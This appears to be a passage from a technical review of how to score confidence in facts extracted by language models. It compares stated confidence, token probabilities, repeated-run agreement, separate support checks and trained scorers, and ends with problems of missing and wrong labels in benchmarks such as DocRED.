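A model writes "0.95" in the same way as it writes "Hexel Labs", by choosing likely text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often those people are right. A token probability, by contrast, comes from the calculation that produced the triple. Repeated runs provide evidence from the model's outputs. If it names Orla as chief engineer in three runs and Tomas in two, the text has left the model uncertain, even if it states a confidence of 0.95 every time.

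A generated number can still reflect the model's evaluation of its answer, so this argument doesn't prove that stated confidence is useless. The case for using token probabilities or repeated runs instead depends on whether they separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

### Evidence from question answering

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) made the early case for repeated runs in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They compared GPT-3.5's stated confidence on five sets of questions with resampling agreement, the share of runs that return the same answer.

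| Source of the score | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated after reasoning, one run | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Confidence stated for several guesses, one run | 0.178 | 0.652 |
| Agreement over five runs | 0.187 | 0.730 |

Agreement ranked answers best, but it was no better calibrated than asking for several guesses. Its lead in ranking came mostly from grade-school mathematics, where its AUROC was 0.927. Without that dataset, the average AUROC was 0.68 for agreement and 0.67 for several guesses.

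On the mathematics questions, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence in every answer after reasoning and was right 93.6% of the time. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, but the scores couldn't be used to rank the answers because every score was the same. In a separate comparison, methods that used token probabilities had a modestly higher AUROC (0.605) than methods that used only the text (0.522).

Later work also supports this view, especially for small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a plain percentage. Jourlin fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions in JSON, and it gave every answer a confidence of 0.95, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested multiple-choice questions and found that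 token probabilities ranked answers better than stated confidence did in both English and African languages. Token probabilities were also better calibrated in the African languages, with an ECE of 0.429 against 0.561, but not in English.

### Scoring a triple from token probabilities

Suppose a triple consists of three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60. There are two common ways to combine them:

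product = 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.60 ≈ 0.582

geometric mean = (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.60)^(1/3) ≈ 0.835

The product of a triple's token probabilities is the probability that the model writes exactly that sequence, given the text before it. The geometric mean is a typical probability per token. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) uses the geometric mean as a triple's confidence score and flags triples below a threshold. Its proof of concept covers answering questions from a finished graph, so it doesn't test whether the score finds wrong triples.

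Neither figure is the probability that the triple is right, and both depend on things that have nothing to do with the facts.

| Tokens included in the score | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| The three in the example | 0.582 | 0.835 |
| The same three, plus 20 tokens of JSON punctuation and field names at 1.00 | 0.582 | 0.977 |
| The same three, plus 20 such tokens at 0.99 | 0.476 | 0.968 |
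| Three tokens at 0.95 | 0.857 | 0.950 |
| Ten tokens at 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.950 |
| 19 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.60 | 0.496 | 0.966 |

Multiplying token probabilities penalizes long names, even when every token is equally probable. The geometric mean corrects for length but can hide a single low-probability token, which may be the one that distinguishes Orla from Tomas. JSON punctuation makes this worse by adding many easily predicted tokens. *Beyond Logprobs* excludes the punctuation from its baseline score and averages only over the tokens of the extracted value.

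Constrained decoding can also inflate the score. In the earlier example, it made the false predicate "founded" ten times as likely, and a program that reads the rescaled probability would treat that increase as added confidence.

Alternative wordings have the opposite effect. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.55 to "founded", 0.25 to "set up" and 0.15 to "started". It is 95% sure of the relation, but the predicate scores only 0.55. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, describes this problem, known as surface form competition, and avoids it by giving the model a fixed set of short answers, such as the numbers 1 to 5. Katz then measures how widely the model spreads its probability over them:

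entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

When the top answer has a probability of 0.60, entropy is 0.97 bits if one rival has the other 0.40, and 2.17 bits if eight rivals share it equally. In Katz's tests, which included identifying causal statements, ambiguous items tended to have higher entropy. A schema gives an extractor a similar fixed set of predicates, but names can still vary, as with "Hexel" and "Hexel Labs".

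Token probabilities are harder to interpret in extraction than in answering a single question, because the model can list the facts in any order. The probability of a triple's first token reflects both how likely the model is to list that fact next and how likely the fact is to be true. If the model might start with Orla, Tomas or Hexel Labs, the three names share the probability, so whichever one it writes will have a lower probability even if the model would go on to list every fact correctly.

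The text before an answer can change whether stated confidence or token probabilities look better. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same, and changed only the prompt they used to measure the answer's token probabilities.

| Score for the same answers | Average AUROC |
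|---|---|
| Token probabilities after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probabilities after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better on average with the bare question, but token probabilities ranked them better with the original prompt. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, which score ranked answers better changed between the two prompts by more than chance could easily explain. For extraction, this favours saving the token probabilities when the model writes the triple instead of computing them later by feeding the triple into a new prompt. The saved scores would still need recalibration, because the average token score with the original prompt was higher than the model's accuracy in all 20 combinations.

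Many commercial interfaces return only text, so many users can't compute any of these scores. Some interfaces do provide log-probabilities, as GPT-4o's did for *Beyond Logprobs*. Lin and colleagues collected log-probabilities only where they were available.

### Counting agreement across runs

Resampling agreement needs only the model's output, so it works with any interface. For triples, the procedure is:

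1. Run the same prompt k times at a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At zero it always picks the likeliest, so the runs would be nearly identical.
2. Standardize the names and predicates so that equivalent triples match, and remove duplicates within each run.
3. Count the runs that contain each triple.
4. Divide the count by k.

The second step can determine whether a triple is kept. Suppose all five runs extract the fact that Orla founded Hexel Labs, but in different words, and the user keeps triples that score at least 0.6.

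| Wording in the five runs | Scores without merging | Score with merging |
|---|---|---|
| "founded" in three, "is founder of" in two | 3/5 and 2/5 | 5/5 |
| "founded" in two, "is founder of" in two, "set up" in one | 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 | 5/5 |

Without merging, the first version of the fact barely passes in one case, and every version fails in the other. Merging too freely causes the opposite error. If three runs give Orla as chief engineer and two give Tomas, a program that merges triples with similar wording could report full agreement.

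Five runs also give a coarse score, because a returned triple can have only five values, from 0.2 to 1.0, and many triples tie. A triple that the model returns 80% of the time still has a one in three chance of appearing in all five runs and scoring 1.0. The standard error of its score is about 0.18 with five runs and 0.06 with 50, but 50 runs need ten times as much computation. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, which went up to 13 runs, each additional run helped less.

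Running extraction several times can recover facts that one run omits. If the sibling triple appears in two runs of five, it gets a score of 0.4. But that score estimates how often the model returns the fact, not how likely the fact is to be true. A model may leave out the sibling relationship because it is a minor detail, and a user who discards low-scoring triples would lose it. This problem doesn't arise in question answering, where every run has to answer the same question, so question-answering results may overstate how well agreement between runs works for triples.

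TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues also propose a score for a whole document. It is the number of triples two runs share divided by the number of distinct triples across both, averaged over all pairs of runs. If two runs return three triples each and share two, the result is 2/4, or 0.5. A low score shows that the extractions from a document are unstable, but not which triples to check.

### Fifty runs per abstract

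*MedKGent* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used resampling agreement to build a medical knowledge graph from 10 million abstracts. An existing tool found the genes, diseases, chemicals and other entities in each abstract and gave each one a standard identifier. Qwen2.5-32B then chose relations between them from a list of 12, in 50 runs at a temperature of 0.7. The identifiers and the fixed list largely solve the merging problem, since two runs that find the same fact will usually produce the same triple.

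Each triple's score was the share of runs that returned it, rounded down to a multiple of 0.05. The system discarded triples that scored below 0.6 and kept 8.9 million, which it combined into about 3 million distinct triples. Zhang and colleagues had two language models and two experts grade samples of the triples extracted from the abstracts.

| Grader | Triples graded | Rated correct or likely correct |
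|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83,438 | 85.44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83,438 | 88.10% |
| Each of two experts | 2,767 | Over 86% |

The kept triples were therefore mostly valid, if "likely correct" counts as valid. But the graders saw only triples that had passed the cut-off, so the results can't show how much the 50 runs improved accuracy, or whether a triple at 0.95 is more reliable than one at 0.60.

When the same triple turns up in another abstract, the system raises its score:

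new score = 1 − (1 − old score) × (1 − score in the new abstract)

For example, scores of 0.7 and 0.9 combine to 0.97. The formula treats the scores as probabilities and the abstracts as independent evidence. If the model misreads a common phrase in the same way in three abstracts, with a score of 0.6 each time, the formula gives the false triple a score of 0.94. Dong and colleagues found that common extraction mistakes do recur across many pages.

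### When every run makes the same mistake

Repeated runs reveal errors that vary between runs. If the model misreads "her brother" every time, all five runs will attribute the job to Orla, and the false triple will score 1.0. Token probabilities have the same weakness, since a model can assign a wrong reading a probability near 1. *Beyond Logprobs* gives the example of a model copying a badly scanned value with high probability.

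Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model agrees with itself on wrong answers. Fifty-three people on a graduate course ran models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question, producing 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Agreement always correlated positively with correctness, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59.

On the science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. Of those majority answers, 48% were wrong, compared with 52% of all its majority answers, so selecting for high agreement barely helped. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when it reasoned step by step, with an error rate of 42% overall and 28% where agreement was high. The error rates themselves are a poor guide to extraction, because these were multiple-choice questions that the models often couldn't answer, whereas an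 extractor has the evidence in front of it.

Jourlin reports that high agreement between repeated runs can be a worse sign than moderate agreement. GPT-OSS 20B answered 181 questions that required combining several facts, five times each.

| Agreement among the five answers | Questions | Majority answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 84 | 21.4% |
| From 0.4 to below 0.8 | 74 | 31.1% |
| Below 0.4 | 23 | 4.3% |

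Jourlin calls this the agreement paradox, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between high and moderate agreement is only a few questions and could easily be due to chance, and the answers with the least agreement were the least accurate. The questions were also unusually hard because Jourlin selected ones that a smaller model got wrong at every stage of its training. This removed many of the easy questions, on which agreement is most likely to indicate a correct answer.

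Agreement between answers was useful on the full set of 500 questions. Jourlin had Phi-4 answer each question five times and sent the 45% with the least agreement to GPT-OSS. The combined system got 55.2% right, compared with 52.4% when it sent the same number of questions chosen at random. Jourlin didn't test agreement on extracted triples, so neither result shows how often an extractor repeats a wrong attribution.

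Using several models can expose some repeated mistakes. At least one of GPT-OSS's five answers was right on 33.2% of the 181 hard questions, and at least one of 15 answers from three models was right on 46.4%. But different models share errors. In a small check by Ding, GPT models and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Adding a second model to the Hexel Labs runs would reveal the false triple about Orla only if that model read "her brother" differently.

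## The view that the score should come from a separate check or a trained scorer

If an extractor wrongly takes "her brother" to mean Orla, it may output a high confidence score for the claim that she is the chief engineer, give those words a high probability and repeat the mistake in every run. Stated confidence, token probability and agreement between runs all depend on the same misreading. A better score needs information from outside the process that made the mistake. This could be the source text, which a second model call can compare with the finished triple, or labels showing which earlier triples were right, which can be used to train a scorer.

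An extractor has to find the facts, resolve the pronouns, choose the predicates and produce valid output all at once, while a checker only has to answer one question about one triple. A few hundred labeled triples would also show that a model usually gets founding places right and jobs wrong, which can't be learned by rereading the Hexel Labs passage.

### Confidence fitted to labelled triples

Extraction systems used labelled outcomes long before language models could state a confidence. ReVerb, an open extraction system that Fader, Soderland and Etzioni released in 2011, found triples by looking for certain patterns of verbs and prepositions. The researchers labelled the triples from 1,000 sentences as right or wrong and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

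P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Each x is a feature of the triple or its sentence, such as whether the sentence is short or whether the triple uses every word in the sentence. The weights w are learned from the labels.

In 2014, Dong and other Google researchers described Knowledge Vault, for which they labeled extracted triples by checking them against Freebase, a public database, instead of paying annotators. If Freebase listed a person's birthplace, they counted a triple as right if it gave that place and wrong if it gave another. If Freebase listed no birthplace, they left the triple out. They fitted a classifier to the output of several extractors and combined its score with an estimate of how plausible the triple was, given the facts already in Freebase. Labeling this way produced millions of labels at little cost, but if Freebase listed only some of a person's siblings,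 a correct triple naming another sibling would count as wrong. The labels also indicated whether a triple was true, not whether the page supported it.

### Checking a triple against the text

A support check gives a second model call the passage and one triple, written as a sentence.

```
Passage: "Orla Venn founded Hexel Labs in Cork in 2011. Her brother Tomas
is its chief engineer."

Claim: Orla Venn is the chief engineer of Hexel Labs.

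Does the passage support the claim, contradict it or do neither? Use only
the passage. Then give the probability, from 0 to 1, that the passage
supports the claim.
```

The prompt leaves out the extractor's confidence, its reasoning and the other triples, because a checker given a confidence of 0.90 may repeat it. The claim itself can still bias the checker. Checking the rival claim about Tomas separately, as in DINCO, would help reveal this bias.

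TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues describe a version that uses a model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The model divides its probability among support, contradiction and neither. The researchers flag triples that have both a low probability of support and a high probability of contradiction. That rule would miss the headcount of 40, because the passage neither supports nor contradicts it. To catch invented values, it would be better to flag every triple with a low probability of support.

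The amount of text the checker receives also matters. If it receives only the second sentence of the passage, it can't resolve the pronouns and may reject the true triple about Tomas. Too little text can also lead it to accept a false triple. Given only a paragraph about an older attack from a long report on a cyberattack, it may wrongly confirm that the hackers used a certain vulnerability, because nothing in the paragraph shows that it is about different hackers.

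Without the source text, a check can only measure plausibility. *Less is More* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cleans up knowledge graphs by having a model score each triple from its subject, predicate and object alone, then deleting those below 0.2. This might remove a triple saying that a company founded a person, but the model would have no reason to doubt Orla's supposed job. Zheng and colleagues were also concerned about errors in the documents themselves, which a support check would accept. Without the deletion step, a system that answers questions from the graphs did worse on all four document collections they tested. They judged the system by its answers, so the result doesn't show how many of the deleted triples were wrong.

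The main practical objection to support checks is the amount of computation they require. Checking 17 triples separately takes 17 calls, each containing the passage. A single call could check all 17, but may be less thorough. Checking only the triples that another score leaves in doubt would also take fewer calls, but it would miss any incorrect triples that the other score rates highly.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

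A second call to the same model may misread "her brother" just as the first did. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, found a similar problem in question answering. They split models' answers into short claims and scored each claim using the model's own check, agreement across samples or a mixture of the two. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4o's scores came from its own check and had an ECE of 0.412, compared with 0.118 for token probabilities after temperature scaling. The model still had the same misconceptions when it checked its claims.

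Cross-examination, in which one model questions another's answer to look for contradictions, lowered the ECE to 0.112. But its AUROC was 0.411, so it still tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, as did the other two methods. Unlike these models, an extractor's checker can read the source passage, so it is less likely to repeat a false belief, but it could still misread the passage in the same way the extractor did.

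A checker from another company should reduce shared errors, and it also lowers the risk, raised by TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues, that a model will favour output from its own family. It won't remove every shared error, since Ding found that models from different companies sometimes choose the same wrong answers. A person can measure the remaining errors by grading a random sample of the triples that the checker accepted.

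### Five checks in parallel

*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) presents CONSTRUCT, a method for scoring JSON output with named fields, such as the vendor, date and total of an invoice. It makes five calls at the same time, however many fields there are. Each call contains the original instructions, the document, the schema and the extractor's output, but asks for a different kind of assessment.

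| Call | Task | Score for each field | Score for the whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argue that the output is wrong, then rate it | None | 0 to 100 |
| 2 | Rate every field | 0 to 100 | Harmonic mean of the fields |
| 3 | Choose a phrase for every field, from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect" | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 | Harmonic mean of the fields |
| 4 | List the wrong fields, then rate the output | 0.1 if listed, 0.9 if not | 0 to 100 |
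| 5 | Assess the evidence for every field, list the wrong ones, then rate the output | 0.1 if listed, 0.9 if not | 0 to 10 |

The program converts every rating to a scale of 0 to 1. A field's final score is the plain average of its four scores, and the output's final score is the plain average of its five.

The harmonic mean reflects the fact that one wrong field makes the whole output wrong. For n fields with scores S₁ to Sₙ, it is

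harmonic mean = n / (1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + … + 1/Sₙ)

Suppose a model extracts an invoice's vendor and currency correctly, with scores of 0.99 and 0.98, but gets the date and total wrong, with scores of 0.03 and 0.16. The ordinary average is 0.54, which makes the output look half reliable. The harmonic mean is 4 / (1.01 + 1.02 + 33.33 + 6.25), or about 0.10. If any field scores 0, as one rated "Likely Incorrect" does, the formula divides by zero, so a program has to set the mean to 0.

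One low-scoring field lowers the harmonic mean less when the output has more fields. With one field at 0.05 and the rest at 0.95, the harmonic mean is 0.46 for 17 fields and 0.72 for 56. It is also not the probability that every field is right, because if every field scores 0.95, the harmonic mean is 0.95 however many fields there are. Goh and Mueller designed the score to find errors, not to be calibrated.

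CONSTRUCT was tested on four datasets: financial news, messages containing personal information, insurance claims and data tables. All four were made or corrected for the study because public benchmarks contained errors. The results on the messages show why each field needs its own score. GPT-5 got 98% of the fields right, but it got every field right in only 46% of the messages.

Five models from OpenAI and Google produced the outputs, and GPT-4.1-mini did all the checking. CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for whole outputs with every model on every dataset. For single fields, it beat a judge that scored each field in its own call, which in turn beat a judge that scored all the fields in one call. Leaving out any one of CONSTRUCT's five calls lowered the overall AUROC by 3.2% to 5.7%, while adding more calls raised it by less than 1%. GPT-4.1-mini could find errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro,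 so a checker doesn't have to be as strong as the extractor.

Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which sells such tools, and their comparison may overstate CONSTRUCT's advantage. The competing judges used a general prompt that covered helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy. CONSTRUCT's prompts cover only correctness and tell the model to be strict. Some of its lead may come from this difference, and comparing it with a strict check of whether the text supports each field would have been a harder test.

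CONSTRUCT can also detect some omissions. In one example, an extractor left the company field empty for a sentence about a firm called Crestview and listed the pronoun "us" as a location. CONSTRUCT scored the company field 0.05 and the location field 0.19. A list of triples has no empty field to mark a missing triple, so an omission there could lower only the score for the whole output.

### Two readings and a trained classifier

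CONSTRUCT gives all its signals equal weight, but a program can learn from labelled outcomes how much weight to give each one. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) compares trained classifiers with simpler scores on GPT-4.1's answers to four sets of questions. On all four, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, beat the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true. The gain was largest on SimpleQA, where AUROC rose from 0.632 to 0.779. But a simpler measure of agreement between repeated answers reached 0.766 there, so most of the gain didn't require training.

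ExtractConf, the method in *Beyond Logprobs*, applies the idea to scanned business documents. GPT-4o reads each document twice, with prompts that should lead to different mistakes. The Hunter prompt names the fields and asks for a value for each. The Mapper prompt asks the model to scan the document and list the values that stand out. The model tends to invent values for missing fields with the Hunter prompt, because it has to fill every slot, and to overlook values that aren't prominent with the Mapper prompt.

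On the Hexel Labs passage, a Hunter prompt for the number of employees might return 40, while a Mapper would list no headcount. That disagreement would be a sign that 40 may be wrong. Repeating the Hunter prompt might miss the error, because it could return 40 again.

The program turns each extraction into 40 features, including whether the two readings agree, the distance between the value's locations on the page in each reading, the token probabilities, the sharpness of the image and the confidence score from the software that converted the scan to text. A tree-based classifier trained on 1,072 labelled invoice fields combines these features into one score.

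The full model had an AUROC of 0.928 and an AURC of 0.043 on 267 other fields, about 27% of which were wrong. It did much better than the single-signal baselines. A perfect ranking of these fields would have an AURC of about 0.039. The model's scores were poorly calibrated at first, with an ECE of 0.199, but recalibrating them on further labelled fields lowered the ECE to 0.034.

The paper also reports 99.1% accuracy among the 80% of fields with the highest scores. This is impossible because only 73% of all the fields were right, so even a perfect ranking would give about 92% accuracy in that group. The figure may describe a smaller group of top-scoring fields.

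Leaving out the Mapper lowered AUROC from 0.928 to 0.911. With only about 70 wrong fields in the test, that difference could be due to chance. Features from the text-conversion software reached 0.896 on their own, which supports the argument that many of the errors came from the scans. The method would therefore lose one of its best signals on ordinary digital text, which needs no conversion.

Much of what the classifier learned carried over to shop receipts, where it had an AUROC of 0.858 without retraining. Its ECE was 0.237, and recalibration lowered it to 0.025 but used labelled receipts. The paper suggests that about 165 labelled fields are enough for a new type of document. However, its test divided 828 fields into five parts, and in the usual procedure each recalibration would use four parts, or about 660 fields, leaving about 165 for testing.

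### Scoring the evidence separately

An extractor can give the right answer but cite the wrong evidence. It might correctly name Tomas as chief engineer but quote the sentence about the company's founding, which would mislead a reviewer. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each extracted field two scores, one for the value and one for its location on the page.

The extractor, Gemini 3 Flash, stays unchanged. A smaller model that can read images, Qwen3-VL-4B, receives the page and the extracted values and draws a box around each value on the page. A small neural network then separately estimates the probability that the value is right and the probability that the box is right. Its inputs include the smaller model's token probabilities and internal activations, and a check of whether the words inside the box match the value.

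Fine-tuning the smaller model to find evidence raised the share of fields it located correctly from 42% to 85%. On the document types used in training, AUROC was then 0.940 for values and 0.867 for locations. But the neural network had learned from more than 75,000 labelled fields, and its scores were much less reliable on unfamiliar forms.

| Documents | AUROC, value | AUROC, location | AUROC, location, without internal activations |
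|---|---|---|---|
| Same types as in training | 0.940 | 0.867 | 0.797 |
| Shareholder notices | 0.611 | 0.636 | 0.778 |
| Foreign-agent registrations | 0.783 | 0.739 | 0.765 |

The internal activations improved the location score on familiar documents but made it worse on new ones. They still contained useful information, but the pattern that identified a wrong location had changed. When Harikrishnan and colleagues continued training on about 120 labelled fields from each new dataset, AUROC for locations rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on the shareholder notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the registrations. A trained scorer therefore needs some labels for each new kind of document, but far fewer than its original training required.

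A system can also have a high AUROC and still be useless. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model located only 2% of the fields on the shareholder notices, yet the location scores had an AUROC of 0.980. The neural network had learned to give almost all boxes a low score, and it accepted only 1% of them at a threshold of 0.50.

### Probabilities for every possible relation

In the approaches so far, a language model writes the answer and something else scores it. CALON, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) introduced in October 2026 in *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction*, extracts facts and scores them in the same step. It is an encoder with 0.6 billion parameters, a model that reads the whole text at once and computes probabilities instead of writing. It works as follows:

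1. The user supplies the text and the permitted entity types and predicates, with definitions if available.
2. CALON considers every stretch of text up to 32 tokens long and divides its probability between the entity types and "not an entity".
3. For each ordered pair of entities, it divides the probability between the predicates and "no relation".
4. It returns a pair if the total probability of the predicates passes a threshold, and labels it with the most probable one.

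The Hexel Labs passage has five entities, so it has 20 ordered pairs. CALON can't invent a headcount of 40, because every subject and object is a piece of the text. It doesn't write any output, so wording and order can't affect its probabilities as they can affect token probabilities. It also gives a probability to pairs it doesn't return. If the probability for Orla and Tomas fell just below the threshold, a user could find the missing sibling relationship by lowering the threshold. But CALON considers at most 24 entities in each text and can't connect facts across separate texts.

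Most pairs of entities have no stated relation. If all pairs counted equally in training, these would dominate, so Wang and colleagues gave them a weight of 0.1. This distorts the probabilities. If the true chance of "no relation" is q and the weight is w, training favours a reported probability of

reported = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With a weight of 0.1, the reported odds of "no relation" are ten times too low. Solving for q gives the correction:

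corrected = reported / (reported + w × (1 − reported))

A reported 0.50 becomes 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05), or about 0.91.

| Reported chance of "no relation" | Corrected chance of "no relation" | Corrected chance of some relation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

A pair that seemed 90% likely to have a relation therefore has less than a 50% chance of having one. The correction needs no labelled data because the researchers chose the weight themselves, but they did use labelled data from the training sources to readjust the thresholds and apply temperature scaling. They then tested CALON on datasets they had not used for training or calibration.

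| Extracted items | Average ECE before | Average ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Relations, with the entities supplied | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Entities | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Participants in events, with the event words supplied | 0.51 | 0.39 |

F1 hardly changed, and ECE for relations fell on 17 of the 18 datasets. These figures cover only the items that CALON returned. Over all candidate pairs, the average Brier score was 0.157 before the correction and 0.158 after it, so the probabilities didn't improve overall. Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it's unclear how well the scores would help a reviewer choose which facts to check.

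Calibration was also worse on new datasets. On held-out data from a training source, the correction and new thresholds lowered the ECE for relations to 0.01, and temperature scaling then raised it to 0.03. On the new datasets, it averaged 0.10.

CALON is at least fast, processing 120 sentences per second on one graphics card. It had a higher F1 than the other extractors on every relation dataset, though none of those extractors was a current general-purpose language model. A user could give CALON the subject and object from another model's triple and use the probability it returns as a separate score, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

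CALON is a small encoder, but it may share the blind spots of large language models because they labelled much of its training data. For some of that data, five models annotated each text and a majority vote usually decided the label. If most of them attached "her brother" to the wrong person, CALON would learn that mistake as correct.

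## Whether facts marked wrong are really wrong

Faulty labels distort tests as well as training. If the text supports a triple but the annotators missed it, the triple is counted as wrong, and high confidence in it is counted as overconfidence.

In the Hexel Labs example, three of the five returned triples were right, and the mean confidence was 0.91. If the annotators had forgotten to list Cork as the founding place, accuracy for the same output would fall from 0.60 to 0.40, and ECE with a single bin would rise from 0.31 to 0.51. Forgetting the founding year instead would change accuracy and ECE by the same amount but affect AUROC differently.

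| Missing from the gold labels | Accuracy | ECE, one bin | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Founding place (confidence 0.90) | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Founding year (confidence 0.95) | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

If the labels omit the founding place, the ranking looks perfect, because the two triples still counted as right have the highest scores. If they omit the year instead, an apparent error ties for the top score. Missing labels therefore make an overconfident model look more overconfident, but they can make its ranking look better or worse.

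If someone regrades the apparent errors and finds that a share s of them are right, the correction is

corrected accuracy = measured accuracy + s × (1 − measured accuracy)

In the example, one of the three facts marked wrong is actually right, so s = 1/3 and the corrected score is 0.40 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.60. Estimating s for a real benchmark is hard.

### How DocRED came to miss facts

*DocRED* (2019) introduced 5,053 documents with 63,427 labelled triples, about 12.6 per document. To save work, a program first suggested triples by comparing the text with Wikidata, and annotators then removed false suggestions and added missing facts. *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?* (2022) compared some of these labels with labels made from scratch. Many facts were missing from DocRED because the suggestions had discouraged annotators from adding enough of their own, and the labels favoured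 popular entities and relations.

*Revisiting DocRED* (2022) presents the first large revision, Re-DocRED, which covers 4,053 of DocRED's documents. Three trained extraction models proposed more triples and people reviewed them, which raised the average to about 30 per document. The revision kept all the original triples, so any false ones stayed in.

Heng, Tong and Wong (2026), in *Re2-DocRED*, found that many facts were still missing. They first applied rules about relations that imply each other. For example, if Cork is part of Ireland, then Ireland has Cork as a part. Applying these rules added 29,580 triples to the training and development sets, an increase of about 29%.

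The test set builds on DocGNRE, a 2023 extension of Re-DocRED, and on triples proposed by language models. The models found entities, paired them by type and checked each pair against the definition of the relation. Five people then reviewed every triple that passed.

| Test labels | Triples |
|---|---|
| Re-DocRED | 17,448 |
| DocGNRE | 19,526 |
| DocGNRE with the rules | 24,933 |
| DocGNRE with the rules and the reviewed proposals | 29,268 |

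More complete labels can raise a model's measured precision considerably. Heng and colleagues trained AutoRE, an extraction model, on their enlarged training set. Its precision was 0.475 against the Re-DocRED test labels and 0.659 against the same labels with the rules applied. A version trained on the older labels gained only one point, from 0.656 to 0.666, probably because it had learned to leave out the same facts as the annotators. Missing labels therefore lower measured precision most for an extractor that returns facts the annotators didn't usually record.

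### Regrading the errors of two extractors

Prompted models haven't learned the annotators' habits, so some of their apparent errors may be facts the annotators left out. Lin and colleagues tested this with the output of Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4.1 on Re-DocRED. For each extractor, they sampled 150 spurious facts, 50 with a wrong relation and 50 with a wrong subject or object. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from different companies than the extractors, judged the samples. The researchers weighted the results by how common each kind of error was.

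| | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent errors that the text supports but the labels lack | 20.5% | 15.8% |
| Apparent errors due to a mismatch of convention | 22.7% | 20.2% |
| Precision with the original labels | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Precision if the supported facts count as right | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Agreement between the judges on relations (kappa) | 0.45 | 0.39 |

In a mismatch of convention, the extractor and the annotators describe the same fact differently. For example, GPT-4.1 used "location" where the labels used the relation for administrative areas. Lin and colleagues don't count these mismatches as correct when calculating precision, because some are still errors under Wikidata's definitions.

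A third judge, GPT-6 Astra, gave similar precision figures of 0.54 and 0.40. But no person checked any of the verdicts, and three models can agree because they all tend to accept plausible facts. In the work of Heng and colleagues, only about a third of the triples that passed automated checks were right according to existing labels or a unanimous human vote. Their models date from 2024, and newer judges are probably better, but that is an assumption.

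Re2-DocRED can't settle the question either. When Lin and colleagues regraded the two extractors with its development labels, precision rose by only about half a percentage point, to 0.426 and 0.311. The new labels all concern pairs of entities that already had a relation, and none matched a triple that the researchers had classified as spurious. The small change is therefore almost no evidence about pairs that the annotators had left without a relation, where most of the missing facts would be.

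The regrading also covered only triples marked wrong. Some triples marked right may be wrong, because Re-DocRED kept the original labels without removing false ones. If 5% of the Qwen triples marked right were wrong, Qwen's precision would fall by about two points, offsetting a sixth of the gain.

The gold labels seem worse for links between entities and Wikipedia pages, which matter when a graph combines several documents. Where an extractor's link conflicted with the gold link, the judges considered the gold link wrong in about 65% of cases for Qwen and 63% for GPT-4.1. Their agreement was much higher here, with a kappa of about 0.9. These percentages apply only to conflicting links, so they don't mean that most gold links are wrong.

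Labels are also missing in datasets other than DocRED. In Qian's tests on cyberattack reports, 19.9% of the extracted items were relevant but missing from the gold labels.

### Labels that are wrong or inconsistent

Other benchmarks have labels that are plainly wrong. Goh and Mueller found many mistakes and inconsistencies in every public structured-extraction benchmark they reviewed, and many apparent model errors were actually label errors. They give examples but no error rate.

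| Text | Gold label | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| An examination on 18/01/1960 | Date of birth | The date is for the examination |
| A course to join "at 40567" | ZIP code | Nothing indicates an address |
| A five-year lease from 1 January 2009 | Ends 31 December 2014 | Five years end in 2013, as the lease's registration certificate states |
| Operations in Louisiana | Geopolitical entity | The same dataset labels Texas as a location |

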